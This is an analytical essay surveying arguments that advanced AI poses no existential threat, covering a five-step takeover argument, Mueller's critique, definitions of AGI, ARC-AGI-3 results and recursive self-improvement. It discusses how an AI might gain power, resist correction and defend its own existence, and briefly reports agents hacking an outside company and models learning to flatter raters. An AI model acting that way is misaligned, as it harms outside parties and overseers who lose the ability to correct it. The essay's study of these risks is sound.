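# Arguments that advanced AI poses no plausible existential threat to humanity

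## The claim being denied, and who denies it

Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether machines could become more intelligent than people, and what would happen to people if they did. Some researchers, including staff at the companies that build today's most capable AI, think such machines could kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity. Other scholars, engineers and commentators think this is unrealistic. The fullest academic statement of their view is *Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper by Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in December 2025. In the subtitle, Mueller calls artificial general intelligence an "illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance".

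### The five-step argument

Arguments for an AI catastrophe differ in detail, but most of them run through the same five steps:

1. Capability: AI comes to exceed people in most cognitive work.
2. Unintended goals: it pursues goals that nobody intended.
3. Failure to correct: people do not notice this, or do not fix it in time.
4. Power: its abilities give it enough control of the physical world to prevail against human opposition.
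5. Catastrophe: it kills humanity or permanently disempowers it.

The capability step is the oldest. In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in the series *Advances in Computers*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) connects Good's passage to the current debate about AI that improves AI, and treats both ideas as speculative. Good's reasoning doesn't establish that such a machine would be dangerous, since a machine could be far cleverer than anyone alive and harm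 nobody. He did add the proviso that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, which is the subject of much of the later literature.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out the remaining steps of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Brundage (2015), the book covers the paths by which a vastly superhuman system might arise, then what would happen by default if one did, and finally strategies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long advocated halting the technology, put the case most starkly in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

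Some people in the AI industry also hold versions of the view that advanced AI poses a plausible existential threat. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects that view, but his *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

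Because the steps form a chain, the probability of the ending is a product, with each step's probability taken on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened:

P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1–2) × P(4 given 1–3) × P(5 given 1–4)

If every factor is 0.9, the product is about 0.59, and if every factor is 0.5, it is about 0.03. A critic can therefore make the product small by refuting a single step, and moderate doubts about several steps can lower it nearly as much. Because of the word "given", the power step concerns a system that already exceeds people at most cognitive work, so the fact that today's chatbots could not run a chemical plant is weak evidence against it. The formula also covers only one route to disaster. A person who deliberately used AI to build a weapon could cause a catastrophe without the AI having any unintended goal.

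### What the terms mean

An existential threat, in this debate, is a threat of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Bostrom's definition in *Existential Risk* is a little wider and includes anything that threatens to end intelligent life from Earth prematurely or to permanently destroy most of what that life could have become. Defining the threat simply as extinction has two problems. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only at the heat death of the universe, so the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, locates the catastrophe in dying out early. The more practical problem is that a definition limited to extinction would leave out a future in which people survive in large numbers but never again decide anything important.

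Hubinger's estimate is about everyone dying, while Christiano's warning is about losing control. So proof that AI could not kill everyone would refute Hubinger's estimate but not Christiano's warning.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. People dispute whether that definition can be made precise, and Mueller thinks nobody has done so. Superintelligence is a stronger notion. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes it as a system that "exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains". Writers often use the two terms interchangeably. Georgia Tech's summary of Mueller's paper, from January 2026, describes AGI as a superintelligence that would be "all-powerful and fully autonomous". The five-step argument requires much less. Its power step needs an AI with enough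 control to win, and a system can have that while being far from all-powerful.

Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. It does not imply malice or any inner life. Suppose a company wants a chatbot to give useful answers, so it trains the chatbot to earn high ratings from customers, and the chatbot learns to flatter them. That chatbot is misaligned in a mild and familiar way. The five-step argument depends on misalignment that is much more serious and that people do not catch.

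### Four ways to say no

Someone who says that AI will not destroy humanity may mean that this is impossible, that it is implausible, that it will not happen soon, or that other problems deserve more attention. These claims need different evidence, but they often appear together. The full headline of Marcus's essay says that AI will not kill all humans "by 2030", which is a claim about timing. Its subtitle calls such scenarios "absurd", a claim about plausibility, and criticizes a constant focus on them, a claim about priorities.

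Calling the catastrophe impossible means that at least one step toward it can never occur. If true, this claim would settle the matter, but few critics defend it outright. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (Newport, 2026), the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport makes a weaker claim than the title suggests. He writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that if it is, many key innovations are still needed. He thinks enlarging today's large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, will not be nearly enough. All of this could be true and superintelligence could still arrive in thirty years.

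A safety researcher pressed Newport on this in a comment under his earlier essay, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*. The researcher agreed that LLMs are not the road to superintelligence and that it would not come within five years, but said neither point was a reason to stop discussing it. If Newport believed superintelligence was impossible in the way time travel is, the researcher wrote, he should say so openly. The challenge is fair, because how reassuring a delay is depends on how long the preparations would take.

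To call the catastrophe implausible is to grant that it could happen but judge the chance too low to plan for. Most of the critics hold roughly this view. Whether the chance is too low depends on the stakes as well as the odds, so two people could agree on a probability of one in a thousand and disagree about whether it deserves a policy.

Another complaint is about priorities, and it is compatible with any view of the odds of catastrophe. Branko Marcetic argues in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026) that there is no need to wait for a possible catastrophe, because AI is already wreaking havoc across society. Marcetic adds that overstating what AI can do has encouraged its use in war and health care before it was ready. That charge is serious if true, but it leaves open whether a later, more capable system could cause something worse.

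### Mueller's paper

Mueller has studied information technology policy for four decades, and he objects to how fear of extinction shapes AI governance. In 2024 he circulated an earlier version of the paper through the Internet Governance Project, which he directs. The project billed it as the first systematic evaluation of the assumptions behind fears of AGI. Mueller critically reviews literature from computer science, economics and philosophy, and finds three connected fallacies in it.

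The first is limitless generality, the idea that a machine could have general intelligence like a person's and that this intelligence could grow without bound. The second is anthropomorphism, the tendency to credit machines with human-like goals, desires and an urge to survive. The third is omnipotence, the assumption that superior calculation would give a machine unlimited control over physical resources and social institutions. Of the five steps, limitless generality corresponds to capability, anthropomorphism to unintended goals, and omnipotence to power.

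Mueller also has a reply to the third step, the failure to correct. He accepts that misalignment happens, and compares it to companies that satisfy a regulation while defeating its purpose. But when a machine does something wrong, he told Georgia Tech, "computer scientists can reprogram it to fix the problem". If that holds for very capable systems, the chain breaks at this step, whatever one thinks about the nature of intelligence. If it doesn't, the point about anthropomorphism is much weaker, because a badly specified goal that nobody can fix is dangerous whether or not the machine wants anything.

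A critical reading can show that an argument rests on an undefended assumption, but the assumption might still be true. To get from "the case for catastrophe is bad" to "there will be no catastrophe", Mueller needs positive reasons of his own. He argues that people can reprogram machines, that an AI would need robots, a power supply and infrastructure to act without human help, and that the laws of physics limit how large a machine can be and how much it can compute.

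Mueller also objects to who is giving the warnings, saying that computer scientists "often aren't good judges of the social and political implications of technology". Marcus similarly thinks that staff at the AI companies lack expertise in how the wider world works, or how wars do. The objection has some merit, since the power and catastrophe steps are largely about factories, armies and governments. But it also applies to Mueller's own side, since one of the best-known people on it is a computer scientist.

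### The other critics

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and is the only one of the three who is not deeply worried about AI's risks. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. Asked about recent incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he blamed leaky test environments and said the agents had done exactly what people asked of them. His explanation rebuts the claim that the agents rebelled, but it is a weaker answer to concerns about misalignment as defined above, since OpenAI presumably did not intend an attack on an outside company.

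LeCun's view of the capability step is about speed. In a Korean report titled *Yann LeCun: "AI rule over humanity is science fiction"*, Park (2026) writes that LeCun told an audience in Seoul that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that progress comes gradually in many fields, so no superhuman AI will suddenly appear and take over. The five-step argument doesn't require sudden progress, but gradual progress does help with correction because it gives people more chances to notice that something is wrong.

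In their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the step from capability to power. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the essay by the Substack writer dkalish, believers in superintelligence treat a more capable model as more or less automatically more powerful, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not. On their account, safety depends mainly on institutions, incentives and regulation, which determine how much power any system gets. In September 2026 Narayanan added that he expects people to stay in control because they will keep doing the parts of a job that are hard to specify as tasks, but that this could break down in a fully closed loop, in which AI improves AI with no people in the process.

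A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, an American research organisation, tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They concluded that killing everyone would be very hard but "not completely out of the realm of possibility". An AI would need an objective that led to extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the means to carry on without people. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps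 without meaning to.

| Critic | Steps rejected | What the critic grants or leaves open | Kind of denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller | Capability (as limitless generality), unintended goals (as a machine's own desires), failure to correct, power | Misalignment happens, and particular uses of AI need rules | Implausible, and in part impossible |
| LeCun | Capability (as a sudden leap), unintended goals, failure to correct | Gradual progress; badly run systems cause incidents | Implausible |
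| Newport | Capability | Superintelligence may or may not be possible; reckless experiments do real harm | Not soon, perhaps never |
| Marcus | Unintended goals (for now), failure to correct, catastrophe | Superintelligence will presumably come eventually | Not soon; extinction implausible |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Power, as an automatic result of capability | A closed loop of self-improvement could break human control | Implausible while people stay in the process |
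| RAND team | None outright; catastrophe looks very hard | Extinction remains possible; whether AI would try is a separate question | Began near "impossible", ended at "very hard" |

These positions do not form a single argument. Newport thinks superintelligence may never arrive, while Marcus expects it eventually. Mueller is confident that computer scientists can repair a misaligned machine. Marcus doubts that the machines would be hard to unplug, but he also writes that none of the safety work sponsored by people who fear extinction has produced a demonstrated solution to "the core problem". Someone who agrees with Marcus that superintelligence will eventually arrive, and with the RAND team about what is physically possible, has given up two of the stronger reasons for dismissing the threat. Their denial then depends mostly on whether an AI would ever come to pursue such a goal and whether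 people would catch it if it did.

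## Can general intelligence in a machine be defined?

Mueller's first objection comes before any question of goals or control. If "general intelligence" means nothing when people apply it to a machine, then the capability step of the five-step argument predicts nothing, and the later steps have nothing to build on. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has agreed on a threshold that separates AGI from the AI that already exists.
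2. "Human intelligence", the usual yardstick, may mean what one brain can do or what a whole civilisation can do.
3. Human intelligence is general because it serves the many needs of a living organism, and a machine has no such needs.
4. So "general intelligence" in a machine is meaningless.

The first two premises are largely true, but they show only that the term is vague and ambiguous. A vague term can still be meaningful, just as "tall" is meaningful even though it has no agreed threshold. An ambiguous term becomes usable once the speaker picks a sense, and here the choice matters a great deal. A machine that matched one educated adult would be about as dangerous as one educated adult, unless someone ran a million copies of it. A machine that matched a civilisation would be far more alarming. Mueller rightly objects to treating evidence about the first as evidence about the second without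 further argument.

The third premise describes what human intelligence is for, which doesn't imply that something built for another purpose lacks the same abilities. Teeth evolved for eating, but a saw can cut too, though it wasn't made for eating. The premise is stronger as a point about goals, since an organism's needs give it something to pursue, but that is a reason to doubt the argument's second step, not its first.

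The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects that intelligence consists of many abilities, which may grow at different rates, rather than one quantity that engineers can turn up. Recent models support this. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, has very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems and then struggles to work out what the user wanted. This makes the model hard to place on a single scale, but it isn't very reassuring, because a highly capable system that misreads people's intentions is close to what the second step describes. Some comparisons also don't need a single scale, since a machine that beats people at every ability that matters in a contest is ahead however anyone weights those abilities.

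### Are people general?

LeCun goes further and denies that even people have general intelligence. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said on a podcast in late 2025, as quoted in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. His example is chess. People play it badly by a computer's standards because they don't have the memory to search enough possible moves, while robots still can't do what any cat can.

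Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. A universally intelligent system would act well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis's definition of general intelligence is weaker and requires only an architecture that could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks that human brains and today's large AI models both qualify, because both approximate a Turing machine, the idealised computer that can run any program. He grants that any finite system must specialise somewhat, but he is impressed that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, could invent chess.

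Hassabis is right that the two ideas differ, but his definition depends heavily on the phrase "given enough time, memory and data". An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could run any program too, and nobody would call it generally intelligent for that. What matters in practice is how much a system can learn with the resources it actually has.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, make much the same reply in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure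 it by how fast it learns new skills.

They also require a good definition to set a feasible goal, be internally consistent, and let people assess progress towards the goal. They judge that all seven rival definitions they tabulate fail at least one of these requirements. Their own definition is also incomplete, because it depends on which tasks are useful and they acknowledge that they haven't yet defined usefulness precisely.

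The new term makes little difference to the question of existential risk. A machine that could learn to beat people at any human task could learn to beat them at hacking, deception and military planning. Goldfeder and colleagues write that AI need not be general to be "groundbreaking and powerful". LeCun, who is not worried "at all" about extinction, co-wrote the paper, which sets something very like the capability step as the goal of the field. His confidence therefore has to rest on his other arguments, about goals and gradual progress.

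Specialisation might still make AI safer if it meant that no single system ever had all the dangerous abilities. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the strongest AI to consist of specialists, which engineers would combine where necessary. But a combination of specialists can be dangerous even if none of its parts is, and so far the industry has built single models with many abilities. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the predecessor to GPT-6.2 Astra, reports that one model leads in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity and science. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that such a model specialises internally, by routing different tasks to different parts. Perhaps it does, but "specialised" would then describe how the model works inside, not what the whole system can do.

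### A formula for intelligence

An exact definition has existed for almost twenty years. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter set it out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They treat an agent as anything that acts, observes what happens and receives rewards, and they score it by the reward it would earn across every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

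Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, while one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that got full reward in the first and none in the second would score 0.125 from these two environments, while an agent that did the reverse would score about 0.001.

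This is a counterexample to the claim that general intelligence in a machine is meaningless, because the formula applies to any agent and involves no brains, organisms or biological needs. But it doesn't provide Mueller's threshold, because no point on the scale marks where "general" begins. It also doesn't resolve Mitchell's objection, since two agents could get the same total with quite different abilities.

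The formula is also hard to use. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that the measure is only asymptotically computable, meaning that a computer can keep improving its estimate but can't in general determine how close the estimate is to the true value. Turning the measure into a practical test therefore takes further work. The weights are disputed too. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is preferable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification but welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decision-making.

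### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

Goldfeder and colleagues also object to definitions this broad on the basis of the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, if every possible problem counts equally, any two search methods perform the same on average.

A small example shows why. Three closed boxes in a row may each contain a coin or not, which gives eight possible arrangements. A player may open two boxes. Averaged over all eight arrangements, every strategy finds one coin, because the contents of one box give no clue about the others. But if neighbouring boxes tend to match, a player who opens the next box after finding a coin, and the far box after finding nothing, will do better than one who picks at random.

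The real world is full of patterns like the second case, which is why learning works. Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't weight every problem equally either, so the theorems don't imply that all agents score the same on it. Goldfeder and colleagues offer a looser version of the argument, in which finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. That would be decisive if learning one task never helped with another, but they accept that training on several tasks can improve performance when the tasks share an underlying structure.

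The theorems still show that no learner is best at everything. This is also true of human brains, yet people came to dominate every other large animal. Goldfeder and colleagues may be right that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will be worse at folding proteins than a specialist AI. But the five-step argument only requires a general AI to beat the people trying to stop it. Those people might have specialist AI, which is a better reason for hope than the theorems.

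### Scoring a machine like a person

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes a more practical approach, starting from tests that psychologists already give to people. It counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. This resolves Mueller's ambiguity by using one person, rather than a civilisation, as the standard. Gary Marcus, who usually sides with the critics, is a co-author.

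The definition relies on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from it, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and give each a weight of 10%. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

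Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. They warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be crippled by a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses that problem by comparing models under a family of averages, on the grounds that a severe deficiency in one domain usually impairs a person as a whole. The choice of average can greatly change the result. GPT-5's ordinary average is 57%, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is zero because one score is zero.

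The score is therefore only as reliable as the choices behind it, but it is still an improvement on having no definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of competing definitions of AGI, lists as one strength that psychologists fixed the ten domains beforehand, so nobody can drop the difficult ones after seeing how a system performs. The audit also notes that it is unclear whether a system may pass by responding to prompts. The definition doesn't include acting autonomously, so a machine that never does anything unless asked could score 100%, while a much more dangerous one scored 60%.

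### From "undefined" to "harmless"

Even if all these definitions fail and Mueller is right that AGI has no clear meaning, it wouldn't follow that advanced AI is safe. Armies conquer countries even though military power has no agreed unit and no threshold separates a great power from the rest. Military power isn't a single quantity either, since a country can be strong at sea and weak on land.

The lack of an agreed definition does make some claims about AGI impossible to test. The Decoder reports that Legg thinks a "minimal AGI", able to handle many human cognitive tasks, could arrive as early as 2028, and that LeCun calls predictions of AGI within a year or two delusional. At the end of 2028, both men could look at the same machines and say they had been right. Arguments for catastrophe that depend on the date of AGI have the same weakness.

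The five-step argument doesn't have to depend on general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues list several strategically important kinds of AI, defined by what each can do, that could arrive before or after AGI. One can engineer and produce pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Another can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A third can run indefinitely without help, acquire resources and defend its own existence. The RAND team thought that an AI would also need to win human help to cause extinction. With that ability added, the capability step becomes the claim that AI comes to exceed human experts at breaking into computer systems, engineering pathogens, persuading people and keeping itself supplied and running. The later steps stay the same, except that the AI's power now has to come from these particular abilities.

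The argument is still valid in form without the words "general" and "intelligence". But a single premise of general intelligence covered every ability on the list, and the first step now needs separate evidence for each one. The abilities also have to occur together in one system or in several that cooperate. If each of the four had a 70% chance of appearing, independently of the others, the chance of getting all four would be about 24%.

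The four abilities probably aren't independent. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many of AI systems' capabilities correlate strongly with the amount of computation used in training. So abilities tend to rise together, even if Mitchell is right that they aren't one thing. An AI might not need all four, either, but keeping itself supplied and running is very demanding. A critic who accepted that an AI could do this against human opposition would have conceded much of the power step. The restatement doesn't resolve that disagreement, but the disagreement is now about machines, factories and power stations, and evidence can settle it.

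A defender of Mueller could say that people fighting for survival would do unexpected things, and that an AI good only at the four tasks on the list might be helpless when they did. To win, it would also have to learn quickly in situations nobody had prepared it for. That seems to be the most useful sense of "general", and it is close to what Goldfeder and colleagues mean by adaptability. Researchers can test it, at least on a small scale.

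### Learning an unfamiliar game

The best-known test of this kind comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's latest benchmark, a collection of small puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. The player has to work out what counts as winning by trying things, and then win, over several levels that get harder. The foundation had ten members of the public attempt each game, and kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

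The score depends on how many actions the AI takes compared with a good human player. For each level, the foundation divides the human's number of actions by the AI's and squares the result, so an AI that takes twice as many actions earns 25%. The foundation also stops the AI after about five times as many actions as the human took. An AI that finished every level at the slowest permitted pace would score about 4%. In March 2026 the best frontier model scored 0.5%, so the models failed to finish most levels.

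That changed within six months. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the standard setup, where the model can carry forward only the notes it saves. On an adapted setup, which preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories, it scored 99.9%. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one. The table includes the later results from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

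| Model | Reported | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Memory explains most of the gap between the two setups. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies, but the adapted one seems more relevant for judging danger, because anyone who puts a model to serious use will give it the best memory available.

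Scores on an older ARC test rose almost as fast. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% on a set of static puzzles, too low to distinguish from noise. In December 2026 Faisal reported that the winner of a public competition had reached 91.25% on the same benchmark.

These results have limits. The games are turn-based, with definite winning conditions and no opponent trying to outwit the player. The foundation had also warned in *ARC-AGI-3* that training a model on many similar puzzles could raise its score without making it better at anything else. It suspected this had happened with the two earlier tests, after Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the tests' colour codes in its reasoning although the prompt hadn't mentioned them. For the newest test, the foundation keeps 110 of the 135 games private, which reduces the problem but can't rule it out.

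Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but disputes the claim by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that the model is AGI, and expects it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. The foundation is preparing a fourth test, on inventing new ideas. This fits Mueller's first premise fairly well, since nobody agrees on where the threshold is and the testers describe the gap they measure as a moving target. But the rapid improvement at learning unfamiliar games is real whether or not anyone calls it AGI, and it weakens the argument that AI can handle only what people have prepared it for.

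### Examples that have aged

Mueller also supports his case with tasks that AI does badly, such as arithmetic. That example was already out of date when his paper appeared in December 2025. Two months earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5 ten out of ten for mathematics, including arithmetic, up from four for GPT-4. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, according to OpenAI. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

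Policy writing has become outdated in the same way. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argued in 2023 that AI was "not actually intelligent" and had imitated only narrow facets of human intelligence. It noted that language models could write a passable school essay but made unpredictable errors. It conceded that AI would someday succeed where it was then struggling, though nobody could say when.

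Some weaknesses have lasted longer. Models still depend on outside software to remember what they have done, and Mowshowitz complained about GPT-6.2 Astra's poor judgement in late November 2026. Either weakness might limit what an AI could do against determined opposition. But a list of current weaknesses can't show that the term "general intelligence" is meaningless, because if it were, failing at arithmetic wouldn't be evidence that a machine lacks it.

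## Can an AI make itself ever more intelligent?

Even a machine that learned unfamiliar games as well as people do would be some way short of a superintelligence. The best-known account of how AI might go further is Good's intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better successor. To get from a series of better machines to an explosion, the argument needs a premise about the size and speed of the improvements, and Good didn't supply one. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor designs one 5% better, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, yet none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that depends on whether the improvements shrink or grow, and on how long each one takes.

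### Wiener's criterion

Mueller doubts that self-improvement could work at all outside narrow tasks, an objection he takes from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. A machine can train itself at chess because every game has a definite result, so it can play itself millions of times and keep whatever wins. Open-ended tasks have no such criterion, so a machine has no way to check whether it has become wiser and can't practise becoming wiser on its own.

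Good's argument, though, is about AI getting better at designing AI, which doesn't require a score for wisdom or general intelligence. Much of that work comes with its own scores, such as how much computation a training run used. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes AI research as mostly digital, with "many clear measures of success". Its co-authors include Hinton and Bengio, as well as staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Mueller could answer that these scores are only stand-ins for what researchers want, and that a machine might improve its scores without becoming much more capable. How far Wiener's criterion applies therefore depends on evidence, a lot of which appeared in 2026.

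Mathematics has the most exact criterion. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a computer checks every step and accepts or rejects the proof. Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Levent Alpöge, released as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A month earlier, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew the three papers over a sign error, the kind of mistake a complete formal check would catch.

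These results fit Wiener's idea, since machines became very good at something with an exact criterion. But mathematics is less like chess than that suggests, because a task with an exact test at the end can still be very open-ended in the middle. Lean can check a finished proof, but it doesn't show which concepts to invent along the way, and people had been looking for the right ones since 1859. Lean also can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving; in this case, people had decided that long ago.

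In protein design, laboratory tests determine whether a design works. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that general-purpose models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code, with some help from specialised models. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets, with a success rate of 11% (UA.News, *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, 2026). That rate is quite useful if a laboratory can discard the failures, but each round of testing takes time, however clever the designer is.

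Luuk (2026) simulated this constraint in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. The simulated agent makes discoveries by testing hypotheses, and its intelligence affects only which hypothesis it tests next. An agent that always chose the best hypothesis finished in about 9 units of time in a digital field, but needed 902 in a physical field, where each test took a hundred times as long. The simulation may be too pessimistic, because a very intelligent researcher might also invent quicker or more informative tests. Still, people who expect an intelligence explosion accept that slow experiments limit progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

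Wiener's point holds up best for work that only people can judge. Chan and colleagues cite a study by Whitfill, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, which found that many code changes that pass a popular benchmark's automatic tests still aren't good enough for a software project to accept. Human approval can itself serve as a criterion, but it is slow and expensive to collect, and a machine that trains on it may learn to flatter the judges. Some judgements that look like matters of taste can eventually be checked, such as whether a research idea will work out. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI predicts this better than human experts do.

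A clear criterion for success makes self-training much faster, but improvement is still possible without one, and Mueller's objection holds only if it isn't. AI research has more criteria of this kind than most human activities. But an AI that became superb at AI research would still have had few chances to practise running a war.

### Newport's objection to language models

AI companies hope that their models will program better versions of themselves. In September 2026 Newport called this a "warmed-over version" of a trope that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s. The idea does date from the 1960s, but its age isn't evidence against it. For most of that time nobody could test Good's reasoning, because no program could do serious AI research.

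Newport's technical claim, that superintelligence would take much more than larger language models, is more substantial. He points out that many of the most impressive AI systems, including those that drive cars and beat people at games, have very little to do with language models. All of this may be true, but a language model could still help to discover a different kind of AI.

Newport can block Good's argument only if language models can't produce the missing innovations, and he gives little argument that they can't. The Riemann proof is some evidence that they can, since a model helped to find a proof that people had sought for more than 150 years. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Alpöge guided the approach, and there is no equivalent of Lean to confirm that somebody has invented the right new kind of AI.

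### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

The philosopher David Thorstad concedes much more. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence makes sense in a machine and that AI may approach the human level. What he denies is that self-improvement would then quickly make AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and he gives four further reasons to doubt it:

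- **Good ideas become harder to find.** In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one.
- **One bottleneck can slow everything.** If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole is only ten times faster.
- **Growth runs into physical constraints**, such as energy and the size of atoms.
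- **Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** Exponential growth in computation has brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

Thorstad uses the first of these effectively against Bostrom, who imagined AI doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with the historical improvement of computer chips and software. But the research needed to keep chips improving at the same pace rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

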